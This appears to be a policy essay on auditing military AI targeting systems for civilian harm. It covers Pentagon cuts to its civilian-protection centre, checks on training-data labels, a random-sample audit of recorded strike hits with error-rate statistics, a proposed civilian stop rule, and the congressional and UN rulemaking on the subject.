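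The savings were small. The centre cost $7 million a year and the whole programme about $80 million, roughly 0.005 per cent of the $1.5 trillion the Pentagon has requested for 2027. The Joint Staff disagreed that the work was redundant. Hegseth offered the commands three options. Nine chose the one that kept the most staff, which still meant a 65 per cent cut, and two asked to keep the full programme. Central Command warned that cuts would increase the risk of misidentifying targets. It also said the programme had made its forces "more lethal", which contradicts the main argument for ending it.

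Because Congress had written the centre into law, Hegseth could shrink it but not close it. In May 2025 the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal that law. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told the inspectors that the department was complying with it in the meantime, since it had named a senior official for civilian harm and the centre still had full-time staff. He also said the centre's work should reflect the current leadership's priorities. The inspectors replied that the law assigns the official and the centre specific tasks, and that filling the posts doesn't mean those tasks get done.

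In April 2026 Colby proposed restarting the programme with 70 full-time staff and moving the centre from the Army to the Joint Staff. Defense One reported in August that the plan could soon go ahead. Lawmakers had been pressing for a change, including in a letter to Hegseth from Crow, Warren and other members of Congress.

There is little data for estimating how many deaths the original programme would have prevented, because the Pentagon rejected a 2024 recommendation from Congress's audit agency to set goals for measuring the programme's effect. Officials interviewed for *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) said it would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the following year. But a serving official told The Intercept that Hegseth's subordinates would have sidelined even a fully staffed centre.

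### Checks on the labels

A new programme could also cover the data used to train targeting software. Most of the checks below are standard practice in data management, and a military could adopt all of them without publishing any targets. No public document shows that any military has adopted them all for a targeting model.

The first measure is to record who assigned each label, when, on what evidence and under which definition of "enemy". A developer could then distinguish a man named on a captured membership list from one whom a drone crew took for a fighter, and leave the second out of the training data. For buildings, the date matters most. A planner who saw that a "military" label was based on pictures from 2013 would have good reason to look at newer ones.

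Records also need a "status unknown" category. In Operation Haymaker, staff recorded a dead man as an enemy killed in action while his identity was still unconfirmed. If the only choices are "enemy" and "civilian", an analyst with no evidence has to guess. Cook and Klawa warn that developers usually fix their categories at the start of a project, and that annotators tend to skip ambiguous examples instead of asking for a new category.

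A developer could leave the unknown cases out of training. That would be safer than calling them all enemies, but the remaining cases would come mostly from places where investigators could work, so a model might do well there and badly in a remote valley. The unknown category also must not be used to avoid the presumption of civilian status, which still applies to any living person whose status is in doubt.

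The military needs a way to change the records in response to outside reports. After US attacks on Venezuela in January 2026, Airwars tried to send Southern Command evidence of civilian casualties and learned that the command had no procedure for receiving it, The Intercept reports. The Pentagon redirected the group to the centre, which had nine employees. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* points out that the military had not published its findings five months after the strike at Minab in Iran, although Airwars had named most of the people killed.

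An email address for reporting errors would be easy to set up, but it would be harder to match a report to a strike, find every record that depends on it, correct those records and tell the sender what happened. An enemy could also send false reports to get real fighters removed from the data. Staff should therefore treat a report as a reason to investigate, and record its source as carefully as they would any other source.

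A model trained on a wrong label can keep the error after the database is corrected. Developers need to know which versions of the model used the old label so that they can retrain them and rescore the people those versions flagged. If a dead farmer's "enemy" label raised his brother's score, correcting only the farmer's record leaves the brother on the list.

Finally, developers need test cases that other people have judged independently, without seeing the model's score or the strike team's conclusion. The cases should include civilians who resemble fighters, such as guards and lorry drivers. Training methods that tolerate random errors can't replace such a test. Cook and Klawa cite research by Northcutt and colleagues, who found that even public test sets had wrong labels in more than 3 per cent of examples on average. They also found that some large models looked better than small ones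 because they had learned those mistakes. Klawa works for a company that labels data for the government, so he has a commercial interest in more careful labelling, but other researchers have studied the same problem.

### An audit of 100 recorded hits

An outside team with security clearances could check a force's existing records by investigating a random sample of strikes. If the force had recorded 2,000 hits on people, the team could number the full list, draw 100 at random and investigate each one. The team must choose the sample itself, or the force could leave out cases it didn't want examined.

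If 12 of the 100 sampled entries are wrong, the best estimate of the error rate for the whole list is 12 per cent, but a different sample might have contained nine or 15 errors. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the true rate is probably between 7 and 20 per cent, or 140 to 400 of the 2,000 entries.

Finding no errors would not prove that there are none. If the true share of wrong hits is *p*, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains none is

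(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 3 per cent of the hits on the list were wrong, a random sample of 100 would contain no wrong hits about 5 per cent of the time. A clean sample of 100 is therefore just about compatible with a true error rate of 3 per cent, which would mean 60 wrong hits on the full list of 2,000. Dividing three by the size of a clean sample gives this approximate upper limit on the error rate.

| Hits examined | Found wrong | Plausible true rate |
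|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 7–20% |
| 400 | 48 | 9–16% |
| 100 | 0 | Up to 3% |
| 300 | 0 | Up to 1% |

Many cases will have no clear answer. Suppose the reviewers check 100 cases and find 12 wrong and 58 right, but can't settle the other 30. The share of wrong hits in the sample could be from 12 to 42 per cent, and allowing for chance widens the range for the full list to about 7 to 52 per cent. That is a poor estimate of the error rate, but Congress would learn that the force doesn't know whom it killed in nearly a third of cases.

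The reviewers also need evidence that the strike team did not supply. If they only reread the file and watch the same video, they are likely to reach the same conclusion. They could interview the dead man's relatives or employers, check whether his phone stayed in use, or send someone to the site. The Pentagon's reviewers of casualty reports from Iraq and Syria almost never visited a site or spoke to witnesses.

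The organisers could estimate how many errors the reviewers miss by mixing in 20 old strikes whose victims outside investigators have already shown to be civilians, and giving the reviewers only the original files. If the reviewers recognise seven of the 20, they are probably missing about two-thirds of such errors. Four errors found in the same way in the real sample would then suggest a true number nearer 11. This correction is rough, because errors that outsiders managed to prove may be easier to spot than the rest.

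The list of strikes may itself be incomplete. The coalition's strike log in Iraq seemed to omit some attacks, and reviewers can't sample a strike that isn't listed. They could compare the list with munitions records, because someone has to account for each missile that leaves the stockpile.

A second audit could sample people whom the software has nominated but nobody has attacked. It would measure the software's precision more directly, without depending on what staff wrote after a death. It might also save lives, since reviewers could remove misidentified people from the list before an attack.

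### What could be published?

A force could publish the results of such an audit without naming anyone or revealing which phones and roads it monitors. An invented example might read: "We recorded 2,000 hits on people this year. Independent reviewers examined 100 and found 58 right, 12 wrong and 30 undetermined. We received 400 outside reports and corrected 35 records. We retrained two models and removed 90 names from our target lists."

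The force could also publish its definitions. If "enemy" includes civil servants in a government run by an armed group, the public can judge whether that definition follows the law. It would also be useful to publish the share of nominations that reviewers reject. A rejection rate near zero could mean that the software is excellent or that reviewers are not checking properly, and an audit could help establish which.

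Other details should probably stay secret. A list of the phone habits that raise a person's score would help fighters avoid detection, and a high miss rate in one district might show them where to hide. Even a total may identify a particular case if a force carries out only three strikes in a country, so the force may have to combine figures from several years or delay publication.

An agency can disclose the scale of a secret programme without exposing its targets. The office of the US director of national intelligence has for years published the approximate number of foreigners whose communications the government targets under one surveillance law, without naming them. Those figures don't show how often the government chose the wrong person.

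### A pause after grave harm

Brian Hudson argues for a "civilian stop rule" that would go further than audits in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary for Foreign Policy In Focus. If there were credible evidence of grave civilian harm, the military would suspend the targeting system in comparable missions, independent reviewers would examine the data and approvals, and the government would publicly explain the system's role. The rule would also cover software that only suggests targets. Hudson notes that the Red Cross has also recommended retesting or suspending military AI when doubts arise about its reliability or legality.

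The rule would have been most useful after Minab, when American forces went on attacking thousands of other targets. Pausing strikes on fixed sites with old files would have given analysts time to look for similar errors. Strikes on missile launchers located that morning could have continued, so a narrow pause would answer part of the military's objection about speed.

The pause would depend largely on who decides whether evidence of wrongful kills is credible. Military reviewers rejected most of the casualty reports from Iraq and Syria, including some that later proved correct. If the same people made this decision, the pause might rarely happen. Wrongful kills that nobody reports would never trigger it.

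Audit results could provide a second trigger. Hudson borrows the idea of an "error budget" from software engineering, where developers stop releasing new versions once a service fails more often than agreed. A similar rule for targeting might suspend a system whenever an audit showed, with 95 per cent confidence, that more than 5 per cent of its hits were wrong. In a sample of 100 hits, at least ten would have to be wrong. Staying within the limit would not make the remaining errors lawful or acceptable.

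### Technical criteria and congressional bills

Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, propose closer oversight for any military system that meets two criteria. The system must depend on machine learning that brings risks such as misidentifying targets or performing worse in unfamiliar places, and the machine learning must contribute to decisions or advice about lethal force, whether or not a person supervises it. The second criterion clearly covers software that suggests targets, and their examples include Lavender and Project Maven.

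The first criterion would miss systems that don't use machine learning. "Where's Daddy?", which tracks the phones of people already marked, may not need it. A database with an old label doesn't need it either, so a system could repeat the Minab error without meeting the criteria. A rule that covered any software used to develop targets would avoid this problem, but it would also cover many harmless programs.

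Simmons-Edler and colleagues also point out that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, doesn't define how much a model must change before the military has to retest it. They want a voluntary international group to set standards for testing, including how well a system works in places unlike those it was trained for. Each government would run the tests with its own staff, so it wouldn't have to reveal sensitive details. This plan is realistic, but it leaves the military judging itself, and a government that tested a model on its own faulty records could honestly report that the model had passed.

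In the summer of 2026, committees in both chambers of Congress put AI rules into their versions of the 2027 defence bill, which are not law. Hudson reports that the House version would explicitly extend the Pentagon's AI policy to systems that influence target development or recommend attacks. He notes that it includes no automatic pause and no guarantee of a public explanation.

*Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a provision from Senator Mark Kelly in the Senate version of the bill that would keep humans in authority over lethal force. This might change little for a program like Lavender, because an officer already has the authority to reject each name. The requirement Arms Control Association reported, that people actually exercise judgement when they plan attacks with AI, could matter more, although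 an officer with excellent judgement can still approve the wrong man if the target's file is wrong.

Civil society groups want stronger rules. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) welcomes the steps in Congress but argues that important gaps remain for civilians. The Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* also calls for robust safeguards in the 2027 bill. For the problem of wrong labels, the most useful addition would be a short provision requiring a yearly audit of a random sample of recorded hits, with the results reported to Congress.

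### The UN process

On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of talks. Experts have two years to write a text, but the governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The United States had wanted a slower process leading to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also opposed binding rules.

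Software that only suggests targets will probably fall outside the text. The United States has defined autonomous weapons in UN submissions as systems that can identify, select and attack targets without further action by an operator. An officer who approves a name from a list supplies that action, even if he spends only 20 seconds on it. The text could still cover a drone that searches an area and attacks whatever it classifies as an enemy vehicle.

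Negotiators could widen the definition of an autonomous weapon, but they might then lose the support of governments that already use decision support systems. A separate agreement on targeting data may be easier to reach, because states could promise to record the source of each label and to investigate casualty reports from outside sources without agreeing on what makes a weapon autonomous.

### Secrecy, speed and adversaries

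Militaries have a strong argument for secrecy while a target is alive. If an investigator asks an aid group whether it employs a particular driver, the driver may learn that he is under suspicion. That risk limits how independently anyone can check a nomination. The argument is much weaker after a strike, because the target is dead and his neighbours already know. Informants and interception methods may still need protection, but cleared reviewers can examine them in private, as inspectors general already do.

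The argument about speed applies mostly to checks before an attack, because an audit takes place afterwards and doesn't cause delays. If each of 100 cases took 40 hours, the audit would take 4,000 hours, or about a year's full-time work for two people, plus the cost of travel and interpreters. Faster tools might help, but they need checking too. The Intercept reports that the centre's AI assistant cut the time needed to produce civilian assessments by 97 per cent in an Army exercise, but gives no figure for their accuracy.

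Some officials also fear that restraint will help adversaries who don't practise it. That is a reasonable objection to some rules, such as a long suspension of every targeting system during a war, but a weak one to correcting labels, because a force that attacks the wrong man wastes a missile and leaves the real fighter free, whatever its enemy does. Officials from the Joint Staff and the regional commands similarly told the inspector general that misidentification wastes munitions and takes staff away from their usual duties.

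A government can pass a rule and then underfund the people who have to carry it out. Congress required a civilian-harm policy and a centre to support it, but the Pentagon cut the staff anyway. For 2026, Congress provided $11.6 million under the heading "conflict operations analysis", but Just Security found it unclear whether the Pentagon had spent the money on civilian protection. A law on audits would therefore need to specify the auditors' budget and their right to see the files. It could also penalise refusal, for example by withholding part of the targeting system's funding until the auditors have finished.
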